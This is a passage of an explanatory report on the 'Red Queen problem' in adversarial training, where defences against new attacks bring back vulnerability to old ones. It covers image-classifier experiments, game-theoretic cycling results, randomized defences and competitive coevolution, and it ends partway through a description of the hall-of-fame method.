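# The Red Queen problem in adversarial training: when a fix for one attack makes a system vulnerable to earlier attacks again

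## What the Red Queen problem is and how it is measured

In machine learning, the Red Queen problem is the tendency of a system to become vulnerable again to an attack it once resisted, because its developers later trained it to resist a different one. It arises in adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail so that it learns to handle them. If each fix undoes an earlier one, attacker and defender can repeat the same few attacks and fixes without the system ever becoming safer.

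In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) started with an image classifier that they had trained to withstand one kind of pixel noise. It sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Under StAdv, an attack that shifts parts of a picture by tiny distances, the classifier labelled only 2.08% of images correctly. Further training on StAdv images raised this accuracy to 54.5%. They then trained the classifier only on another attack, which may change every pixel by a small amount, and accuracy under the same StAdv attack fell to 11.17%. After another round of training, on an attack that alters colours, it fell to 3.93%, close to its starting level.

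### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has built to make a model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Their method of finding such changes was slow, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast one called the "fast gradient sign method". It works out which direction of change in each pixel raises the network's error, then moves every pixel one small step in that direction. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits had an error rate of 89.4% on images altered this way. When Goodfellow and colleagues added such images to the training,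 continually regenerating them against the current state of the network, the error rate under the attack fell to 17.9%.

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

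Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each input x has a correct label y. These pairs come from the distribution D, and E is the average over D. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, chosen from a set S of allowed perturbations, such as all those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

The inner maximisation in the formula is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of each input that increases the loss the most. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. In practice, a training program takes a batch of labelled images, attacks each one using the current weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It then repeats the process with the next batch. For the attack,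 Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the small gradient step several times and pulls the result back inside S after each step.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack works, because the loss is then small for every perturbation in S. The guarantee is only as reliable as the search for the worst perturbation, which is approximate for a neural network. It also covers only perturbations in S, and a developer has to choose S.

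The Red Queen problem arises from that choice. If a developer trains with a set S that describes attack A and later, when attack B turns up, continues training with a set that describes only B, the objective no longer penalises failure under A. The model may then lose its resistance to A, although it may keep it if the two attacks overlap or the weights happen to change little.

### Where the name comes from

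In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country you must run as fast as you can just to stay in place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the image in 1973. Fossils suggested to him that a group's chance of extinction does not depend on how long it has existed. He proposed that living enemies explain this, because whenever one species adapts, another adapts in response. Species therefore keep evolving while, according to *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014), their average relative fitness stays constant.

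That description fits two different processes. In an arms race, hosts become more resistant and parasites more infective, and each new defence adds to the ones before it. Under fluctuating selection, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common, so rare types have an advantage and spread. The parasites then adapt to those types, and types that had declined can come back. Biologists disagree about which of these processes to call "Red Queen". *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, a study of a single-celled host and its parasite, uses the name only for fluctuating selection, while *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* notes that others apply it to both. The same pair of species can also switch from one process to the other. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a bacterium and a virus that infects it, kept together in the laboratory, whose long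 arms race changed to fluctuating selection, apparently because the accumulated resistance had become too great a burden on the bacterium.

Writers on AI use the term even more loosely, often for any contest without an end. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for continual adaptation in general. In that paper's method, each new program must defeat all its predecessors, a rule adopted to keep the programs from cycling. This report uses the term narrowly, for the return of old weaknesses, which is closest to fluctuating selection.

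### Regression, new attacks and conflict

A system that has been through several rounds of adversarial training can still fail in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

Regression occurs when an attack that an earlier version was trained to resist works again, as in the StAdv case. A common cause is forgetting, in which the system loses a defence that later training no longer exercises. The obvious remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old attack into later training.

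Alternatively, the defense may still stop the old attacks but fail against a new one. The defender has then made progress, but not enough, and replaying old attacks does not fix the remaining weakness. Reports that a model has been newly broken usually fit either case, which is one reason people confuse the two.

Resistance to A and resistance to B may also conflict, so that no order of training gives both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call such pairs of attacks "mutually exclusive perturbations". They proved that such pairs exist in a simple artificial two-class task, where no classifier can do better than a constant guess on average over the two attacks.

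Conflict is hard to distinguish from forgetting because in both cases attack A works again after the developer trains on B. Training on both attacks together helps separate the two explanations. Dai and colleagues repeated their experiment using, for each image, whichever known attack did the most damage, so that old attacks never dropped out of training. At the stage where the other network's accuracy under StAdv had fallen to 11.17%, this one's was 56.68%. Its accuracy under the newest attack was 36.9%, against 41.63% for the network trained on that attack alone. One network could therefore keep most of both defences, so forgetting explains most of the collapse. The gap of about five points under the newest attack could reflect some conflict as well.

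*Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) similarly compares joint training on two attacks with sequential training, first on PGD and then on the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, accuracy under PGD was 2.56% after sequential training and 94.29% after joint training, a clear case of forgetting. On CIFAR-10, joint training gave higher accuracy than sequential training under PGD (42.56% versus 17.14%) but lower accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (49.81% versus 60.24%).

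The causes can also overlap. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure of sequential training mainly to the weights drifting out of the region that resisted earlier attacks, and much of that drift to attacks that pull the weights in conflicting directions. A joint-training check can therefore show that one network can hold both defences, but it does not rule out that conflict between the attacks contributed to the loss of the earlier defence.

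### What the usual scores can and cannot show

The percentages so far are robust accuracies, meaning the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. There are two common ways to combine these accuracies across several attacks. Average accuracy is their mean. Union accuracy is stricter and counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in a stated set. Tramèr and Boneh consider this worst case for each input the more natural measure for security, since an attacker can choose whichever attack works.

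Average accuracy across attacks can hide a severe loss of robustness to one of them. When the network in the experiment by Dai and colleagues became vulnerable to StAdv again, its average accuracy over the three attacks it had met was 41.11%, but its union accuracy over the same three was 7.95%.

Union accuracy has a limitation of its own, which matters more here. It can show that some attack works, but not whether the system used to resist that attack. Over all four attacks in that experiment, union accuracy was 5.87% before the network trained on the every-pixel attack and 7.74% afterwards. The score barely changed, but the network's weak point had moved. Before this training, the network had almost no resistance to the every-pixel attack (6.09% accuracy). Afterwards, it resisted that attack tolerably well but had lost most of its resistance to StAdv.

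Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, avoid this by setting separate requirements for old and new attacks. A defence must keep its error low on attacks it has already met. It may do somewhat worse on an attack that has just appeared, but must recover within a fixed time. Failures on old and new attacks are therefore scored separately, so a system can fail the requirement for old attacks while meeting the one for new attacks.

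Outside image classification, researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. If every test input to a classifier counts as one attempt, attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100%.

### The cross-play matrix

Developers can detect regression directly by saving every version of the attacker and the defender, then running each attacker against each defender. The results form a table called a cross-play matrix, in which each entry here is an attack success rate. In the following invented example, a developer trains defender D1 on attack A1, then trains it further on attack A2 to obtain D2.

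| Invented case 1 | D1 (trained on A1) | D2 (then trained on A2) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 70% |
| A2 | 75% | 6% |

Each row shows how often one attack succeeds against successive defenders. In the row for A1, the rate rises from 5% to 70%, so the training that stopped A2 made the system vulnerable to A1 again, which is called regression.

A second invented developer goes through the same steps and also tests an attack, A3, that neither defender has met.

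| Invented case 2 | D1 (trained on A1) | D2 (then trained on A2) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 7% |
| A2 | 75% | 6% |
| A3 | 81% | 80% |

Each column shows how well every attack works against one defender. Against D2, A1 and A2 both succeed less than 10% of the time, while A3 succeeds 80% of the time. D2 is easy to break, but it has not lost any robustness. A3 would have beaten D1 just as well, so training on A2 did not create this weakness.

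Suppose both developers test their newest defender, D2, only against the attacker they have just trained it on. Both find a success rate of 6% and conclude that the repair worked. If each instead trains a new attacker against D2, the attacker in the first case may rediscover A1 and succeed 70% of the time, while the one in the second may find A3 and succeed 80% of the time. These results look alike, and so would charts of the latest attacker's success over many rounds, which would rise with each new attack and fall with each repair in both cases. The entry for A1 against D2 distinguishes the two cases, but the developers can fill it in only if they have kept A1.

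Biologists faced the same ambiguity and settled on much the same test, the time-shift experiment, in which they expose hosts from one date to parasites from several others. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, resistance and infectivity increase steadily over time in an arms race, whereas under fluctuating selection each side does best against opponents from the recent past and worse against older ones. Viruses from horse chestnut leaves followed the fluctuating pattern, as they infected bacteria from the recent past best and were less likely to infect bacteria from four months earlier.

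Evaluations of AI systems seldom include such a test. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) criticizes most safety evaluations of language models for running a fixed set of attacks against a fixed model just once. It proposes cross-play between attackers and defenders that adapt to each other over many rounds, but has no results so far. Researchers who attacked and repaired Go programs over several rounds did publish a matrix.

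To test an old attack against a new defender, one can either replay stored adversarial examples or rerun the attack method to build new ones, and a matrix should use one or the other consistently. The choice hardly mattered for the adversarially trained network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested, which misclassified 19.6% of the examples built against its predecessor and 17.9% of those built against itself. It could matter a great deal with an attack that searches harder, because stored examples may narrowly fail where a new search would succeed. A high error rate on stored examples is therefore good evidence that an old attack works again, but a low rate is only weak evidence that it still fails.

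Two rounds are enough to establish regression, but establishing cycling, in which the same strategies return repeatedly, takes a long series of saved versions. Although mathematicians can prove that some simplified contests cycle forever, cycling in a trained system has to be observed. In biology, *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* similarly warns that fluctuating selection can be mistaken for steady escalation if the observations cover too short a time.

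## Mathematical results: when alternating attack and defence never settles

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game in which alternating replies never settle. Suppose Ann and Ben take turns, and each chooses the best response to the other's last move, meaning the move that does best against it. Ann opens with rock, Ben answers with paper, Ann with scissors, Ben with rock, Ann with paper and Ben with scissors. Ann then returns to rock, and the same six moves repeat. A developer who trains each new defence only against the latest attack follows much the same strategy.

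Rock-paper-scissors has a Nash equilibrium in which both players pick each move with probability one third, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this equilibrium "mixed" because it requires randomness. The game has no "pure" equilibrium, which would be a pair of fixed moves. Players who respond only to the last move never reach the mixed equilibrium.

### Responding to the whole history

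In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the record of all the opponent's past moves. Suppose Ann and Ben now move at the same time, both open with rock, and both switch only when another move would do strictly better against the record. A win counts 1 and a loss −1.

After round 1 the record holds one rock, so both play paper. After round 2 it holds one rock and one paper. Against those two moves paper would score 1 in total, scissors 0 and rock −1, so both play paper again. After round 3 paper and scissors tie at 1, and both stay with paper. After round 4, with one rock and three papers on record, scissors would score 2 and paper 1, so both switch. They then play scissors six times, rock nine times and paper twelve times, and every later run is three rounds longer than the one before.

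The moves still cycle, in longer and longer runs, but their overall shares become more equal. After 31 rounds, the moves played are 32% rock, 48% paper and 19% scissors. After 1,306 rounds they are 31% rock, 33% paper and 36% scissors, although the last 87 moves were all scissors. Someone who knew only these percentages could win 0.16 points per round against the 31-round mix and about 0.02 against the 1,306-round mix.

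Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Convergence can be very slow, however. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that all zero-sum games converge at least this fast. Wang (2025) disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* by constructing a game with ten moves per player in which the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/∛t. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that there is no limit to how slow convergence can be. In one of their games, with 76 moves per player, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

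Lloyd Shapley showed with a counterexample in the 1960s that even the averages may fail to converge outside zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game with many equilibria, the averages approach the set of equilibria but may not settle on one. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, describes games in which they never settle, however the players break ties.

Remembering old opponents turns an endless cycle into limited progress. In adversarial training, the practical counterpart is to train against an archive of past opponents, which researchers have tried in simulated evolution. But the guarantee covers only the average over all past versions of a player, and the newest version may be as weak as ever. In round 1,306, for example, both players choose scissors, which always loses to rock. The theorem therefore doesn't help a developer who deploys only the latest defender.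 To benefit, the developer would have to keep the old versions and draw one at random for each input.

### Learning in small steps

Developers do not usually compute a complete best response. They adjust a network's weights by small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. A game with two numbers shows what can happen. One player controls x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other controls y and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither can change the product alone. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same moment, then

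$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h\,x_t .$$

Squaring and adding gives the new squared distance from the equilibrium:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+h^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The cross terms −2hxy and +2hxy cancel, so each step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by √(1+h²). This factor is always more than 1, so the players spiral outwards. With h = 0.1, they go once around the equilibrium in about 63 steps and end up 37% farther away. With h = 0.01, they still circle, but a circuit takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by only 3%.

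Taking turns helps a little. If y responds to the new value of x instead of the old one, the quantity x² + y² − hxy stays exactly constant. For any h below 2, the players then travel around a fixed ellipse, so they no longer drift away but still don't converge.

The known practical case is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real photographs. Gradient training can make the two networks circle in this way instead of settling.

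More careful learning rules have the same problem. A player's regret is the difference between what it earned on average and what the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. "No-regret" rules drive this difference to zero whatever the opponent does. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of these rules, in which each player favours the strategies that would have earned the most so far, but a penalty discourages it from relying on just one. They showed that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the available moves, almost every course of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties.

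The proof tracks how much each strategy would have earned relative to the others. In the space of these relative payoffs, a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so it cannot shrink to a single point. A second quantity stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, and prevents the players' strategies from drifting off for good. Together, these two properties force play to return close to where it started. The players' average strategies still converge to equilibrium, as in fictitious play, so a player can have very low regret while play keeps cycling. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, play itself can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium that is pure.

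Their result assumes continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that with steps of fixed size, players move away from an equilibrium of this mixed kind, as in the xy game. It also proves that in generalised forms of rock-paper-scissors, two identical learners taking large fixed steps cycle while their averages converge.

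Mathematicians know ways to stop the circling. "Optimistic" versions of these rules can bring the latest strategy to equilibrium. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) does this with regularisation, adding to the reward a term that depends on the players' strategies.

### A classifier that reverses itself every round

The games so far are abstract, but *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training itself can fail to settle, for a model simple enough to analyse completely.

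The model is a linear classifier. Each input consists of several numbers, called features, and has a label y of either +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Feature i averages μᵢ when the label is +1 and −μᵢ when it is −1, and the features are independent once the label is known. Training minimises the hinge loss, which penalises wrong answers and narrowly correct ones, plus a penalty on large weights.

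The attacker may shift every feature by up to a budget ε. A feature is robust if the size of its mean exceeds ε, because no allowed shift can then reverse what it indicates on average. Any other feature is non-robust. It may still be useful on unaltered inputs, but the attacker can cancel or reverse its average signal.

Balcan and colleagues treat adversarial training as alternating best responses. The attacker finds the perturbations that do the most damage to the current classifier, and the learner then finds the best weights for the perturbed data. For a linear classifier the worst perturbation has a simple formula:

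$$\delta(x,y) = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w).$$

It pushes every feature by the full budget in whichever direction hurts, and it is the same for every input with the same label.

Their central theorem is that if the weight on a non-robust feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and if it is negative, it becomes zero or positive. This is because when the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the feature for inputs labelled +1, moving its mean from μ to μ − ε, which is zero or below for a non-robust feature. The learner then trains on this shifted feature, and because its mean is not positive, its best weight is not positive either.

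In one example, a feature has a mean of 0.01 for inputs labelled +1, and the attacker's budget is 0.02. For inputs labelled −1, all the signs are reversed.

| Round | Weight before the attack | Shift for label +1 | Mean after the shift | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | negative |
| 2 | negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | positive |
| 3 | positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | negative |

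In round 1 the attacker moves the mean to −0.01 and the learner flips the weight, which protects the classifier against the downward shift. In round 2 the attacker starts again from the original data and moves the mean up to 0.03, and the learner flips the weight back. By round 3 the downward shift works again, as it did in round 1. This is regression in the strict sense, and it repeats for as long as the two sides continue.

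Here the Red Queen problem arises even though the set of allowed perturbations stays the same throughout. The learner fits only the perturbations from the latest round, so it loses its defence against earlier ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Dai and colleagues, by contrast, the developers changed the kind of perturbation they trained on.

A weight whose sign keeps flipping could still converge by shrinking towards zero. Balcan and colleagues therefore also analysed data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weakly informative non-robust features. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the learner puts substantial weight on the non-robust features in every round, so the weights never converge.

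### Why the equilibrium ignores the feature

This game has a pure equilibrium, but alternating best responses do not reach it. At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the example feature by only 0.01, half the budget, which makes its mean exactly zero for both labels. The feature then has no average signal for the learner to use, and any weight on it incurs the penalty, so the best weight is zero. At zero weight, shifting the feature does not change the loss, so the attacker has no reason to move either. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of the game gives all non-robust features zero weight, and that all equilibria have the same classifier.

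The attacker's equilibrium move is milder than the worst-case attack, because a full shift to −0.01 would leave a signal in the reversed direction that the learner would learn to use.

There is a direct way to reach the equilibrium classifier. Because the worst perturbation has a formula, the learner can put it into the objective and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1 - y\,w^{\top}x + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2 ,$$

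where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Balcan and colleagues call this "optimal adversarial training". The learner now takes account of how the attacker would respond to each possible set of weights, instead of fitting the last response. In the example, a positive weight w on the feature earns an average of 0.01w from its signal and costs 0.02w through the attack. A negative weight loses on both counts. Zero is best, and the learner has no reason to leave it.

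Replay would also work in this one-feature case. Suppose the learner trains on the examples from every round together, while the attacker targets the newest classifier. After the first attack, the stored examples have a mean of −0.01 and the weight is negative. The second attack adds examples with a mean of 0.03, which raises the overall mean to 0.01 and makes the weight positive. The attacker then shifts the feature downwards twice more, and after the fourth attack the overall mean and the best weight are both exactly zero. Each attack moves the overall mean less than the one before, and the final mixture holds three downward shifts for every upward one. A learner that kept only one copy of each distinct attack and weighted the two equally would have stopped at a mean of 0.01, still relying on the feature.

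### The experiments and the effect of step size

Balcan and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with the same mean and budget as the example. One robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features each gave only a weak signal. They trained on 10,000 inputs for 50 rounds and counted a test input as robustly classified if it lay farther from the decision boundary than the attacker could push it.

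Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% robust accuracy. When the worst case was built into the objective, both figures were 70%, as expected of a classifier that relies almost entirely on the robust feature. The stable defence therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by 30 percentage points, and a developer who looked only at those inputs would have preferred the classifier with no robustness.

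The other test used handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST dataset, again with a linear classifier. Each round was an attack followed by five gradient steps. After ten rounds with an attack budget of 64/255 of the brightness range, robust accuracy was about 20% under alternating training and about 80% with the worst case built in. The weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round under alternating training. At a budget of 96/255, robust accuracy was 0% under alternating training and about 50% with the worst case built in. At 128/255, it was 0% for both methods.

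In these experiments, weights keep changing and defences fail. The experiments do not include a cross-play matrix, so only the theorem supports the claim that a particular earlier attack works again.

The most useful finding for practice is that alternating training loses robustness when it takes more than one gradient step per round. With a single step, it was about as robust as the version with the worst case built in. One extra step lowered its robust accuracy by 10 points and two extra steps by almost 20 in total, whereas extra steps slightly improved the other method. The formulas explain the match at one step, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. At the current weights, the loss on freshly attacked data and the loss with the worst case built in have the same gradient, so both methods take the same first step. They differ from the second step on, because alternating training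 continues to fit an attack computed for the earlier weights.

The usual procedure of Mądry and colleagues generates new attacks for each batch and then takes one training step, so it is closer to the safe case. The theorem assumes that the learner fits each round's attack completely, so it gives no reason to expect sign flips when the learner takes only a small step before the next attack. Repairing a model in rounds is more vulnerable to sign flips, because a developer who collects a batch of successful attacks, trains on them until the model resists them, and only then looks for new ones comes much closer to a complete best response.

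The theorem also assumes that features are fixed and independent and that the worst perturbation has a formula. Neither is true of deep networks, which learn their own features. The proof therefore does not cover training a language model against an attacking model, although developers who do this also alternate between two learners. The theorem also gives the attacker the same set of perturbations in every round, so it does not show whether training against colour changes should weaken a defence against spatial shifts.

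### When a defender has to randomise

The linear game has a stable classifier, but other versions may not. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied two-class problems in which the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input altered or for the distance moved. They proved that no pure equilibrium exists, so once the defender has trained against the best attack, a different attack always works better against the new classifier.

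If perturbations carry no penalty, an attacker loses nothing by pushing every input towards the decision boundary, even when this changes no prediction, and the two sides can then reach a trivial equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues assume no penalty, and give this as the reason their game has a pure equilibrium while the one studied by Pinot and colleagues has none. Some penalty seems realistic, since real attackers have limited time and may wish to avoid detection. Still, the theorem of Pinot and colleagues guarantees only that the attacker will switch to a different attack, which need not be an earlier one. It therefore proves that the game has no pure equilibrium, but not that the attacks cycle.

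*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which attack and defence cycle if each side keeps responding to the other's last move. Half of the inputs belong to class A and sit at position 0 on a line. The other half belong to class B and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. One assigns only the far left to class B, and the other assigns only the far right to it.

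Each classifier is wrong a quarter of the time without an attack, because it misclassifies half of class B, and is always wrong under attack. Against the left-hand classifier, the attacker moves class A from 0 to −1 and the class B inputs at −1 to 0. If the defender responds by switching to the right-hand classifier, the attacker moves class A to the right instead. The defender then switches back, and the first attack works again.

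Suppose the defender instead tosses a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. Class B inputs are still always misclassified, but class A inputs are misclassified only half the time, whichever way the attacker moves them. The error rate falls from 1 to 3/4. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose the direction, neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, so the cycle ends in a mixed equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues proved that when both sides may randomise, a mixed equilibrium always exists, at least approximately.

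The example depends on the defender having only those two classifiers. A classifier that always answers "class A" is wrong on exactly half of the inputs whatever the attacker does, a lower error rate than the coin toss gives. More generally, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. The developer may not be able to train that deterministic classifier, so randomising among the classifiers they can train can still help. Most of this theory covers only two classes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) set out to extend it to more in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

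In practice the gains have been hard to confirm. Pinot and colleagues trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 adversarially and a second on adversarial examples built against the first. Their mixture used the second classifier for a random 20% of inputs. Its accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture was 55%, against 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) reported in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that existing methods of building such mixtures had proved more vulnerable than first claimed, which makes a 13-point gain doubtful. Meunier and colleagues measured a gain of just over one point on the same dataset. Training a mixture of two models took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training a mixture of four took about twelve times as long.

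## Simulated evolution: experiments with competing populations

Theory shows that simple contests can cycle forever, but not how often more complex ones do. Since about 1990, researchers in evolutionary computation have studied this question by simulating two competing populations. An evolutionary algorithm gives every candidate in a population a score, called its fitness, then discards the low scorers and builds the next generation from altered and recombined copies of the rest. In competitive co-evolution, a candidate's fitness depends on how well it does against members of an opposing population that is also evolving. Researchers can run these simulations for thousands of generations and save the best candidate from each.

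### Test cases that evolve

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used the method to search for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each step compares the numbers at two positions in a sequence and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For sequences of 16 numbers, human designers had cut the list from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

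Hillis first evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each network by the share of random test sequences it sorted correctly. The populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, partly because almost every surviving network passed almost every test, so the scores no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones. The best network had 65 comparisons.

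Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of this second population, which he called the parasites, was a group of 10 to 20 test sequences. It earned a point for every sequence that the network facing it failed to sort. Whenever a flawed type of network became common, tests that exposed the flaw spread, and the flawed type lost its advantage. These runs did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network had 61 comparisons. Hillis reports only each method's best result, not the spread over many runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

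He describes "successive waves of epidemic and immunity", which sounds like the fluctuating selection that biologists observe, but he did not check whether old tests became effective again. This hardly mattered for his purpose, because a network that correctly sorts every sequence of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 values, so 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a finished network works. Nobody has such a complete test for an image classifier or a language model. Their developers have to judge progress by results against particular opponents, which are easy to misinterpret.

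### Why a fitness curve can mislead

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, explained why fitness scores don't reliably show progress when two populations evolve against each other. Because fitness is measured against current opponents, it stays flat if both populations improve at the same rate, but also if both cycle through the same strategies or drift at random. If the defenders' fitness rises, the defenders may have become stronger or the attackers weaker.

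In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained a team of four defenders against an attacker that designs enemy units and sends them across a board. Hill describes the defenders' survival time as rising overall but with large oscillations, and attributes the dips to new attacking strategies. The published curve is a drawing of the typical pattern, not data from a single run. Hill did not play saved versions against each other, so the dips could equally be due to old attacks returning. Hill also suggests that the cycle of strategies protects the defenders from forgetting, because the attacker may return to any strategy it has dropped. That could be true if the attacker returns to old strategies often, but the defenders may equally lose a skill while they do not need it.

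Hill also tried stopping one side from adapting. Defenders trained against an attacker that acted at random survived for 216 steps on average, compared with 83 in the full contest, mostly because their opponent was weaker. They had learned much less, spreading out to cover separate lanes in only 13.2% of episodes, compared with 92.6% in the full contest. Because the random attacker was both weak and unchanging, the experiment cannot show whether the defenders needed an opponent that kept changing or merely a competent one. Training them against a skilled attacker with a fixed strategy would have separated the two explanations.

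Cliff and Miller's remedy was ancestor testing, which fills in half of a cross-play matrix. After the run, the experimenter plays the champion of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations. They displayed the results as an image with one pixel per contest. Champions beat all older opponents if progress is steady, but if the populations are cycling, they beat opponents from some generations and lose to others, which produces bands in the image. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's "master tournament" adds opponents from later generations, which completes the matrix.

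The most common outcome in these experiments has been cycling, in which populations drop strategies and later rediscover broadly similar ones. Researchers call success against a population's own past opponents historical progress. Such success does not establish global progress, which is success against opponents the population has never met.

### Cycling in a game of numbers

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, reduced the problem to three games played with numbers. In one of them, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players are compared only in the position where they differ least, and the higher number there wins. With players P = (6, 8), Q = (2, 9) and R = (3, 6), Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R.

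| Contest | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Deciding position | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q against P | 4 | 1 | second | Q |
| R against Q | 1 | 3 | first | R |
| P against R | 3 | 2 | second | P |

Suppose a search starts with P and always moves to a player that beats the current one. It can go from P to Q to R and back to P, and each step looks like an improvement because the new player wins. An outside judge who scored the players by the sum of their numbers would give them 14, 11, 9 and then 14 again. Testing each player only against its immediate predecessor would never reveal the loop, but testing R against P, two steps back, would reveal it because R loses to P.

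Watson and Pollack call this property of a game "intransitive superiority". They also found that a search can oscillate or fail even in games without this property. One cause is that a player's score against its current opponents can differ from its quality by an outside standard.

One way this happens is disengagement, in which one side gets so far ahead that contest results no longer separate stronger players from weaker ones on either side. Suppose a player is now a single number, the higher number wins, all defenders lie between 80 and 90, and all attackers lie between 20 and 30. Every attacker loses every contest, so an attacker at 30 has the same fitness as one at 20 and selection cannot favour it. The defenders all have perfect scores, so selection no longer removes the weaker ones either. Both populations then drift as mutations occur. If most mutations are harmful, the defenders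 get worse until the attackers start winning again.

In a fitness graph, disengagement followed by recovery can look just like cycling, but it has a different cause and remedy. To keep the contest informative, some researchers reward attackers most for beating some of the defenders instead of all of them. Disengagement also means that a developer's defence may decay even if the training set still contains all the earlier attacks, because those attacks have become too weak to test it.

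### The hall of fame

The best-known remedy for cycling is to keep old opponents in the contest. Rosin and Belew (1997) introduced a "hall of fame" for this purpose, along with two other techniques, and tested them on the game of Nim and on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. With attackers and defenders, it works as follows:

1. Play each defender against a sample of the current attackers and a sample of past champions from the attackers' hall of fame.
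2. Add up its results, keep the best defenders and breed the next generation from them.
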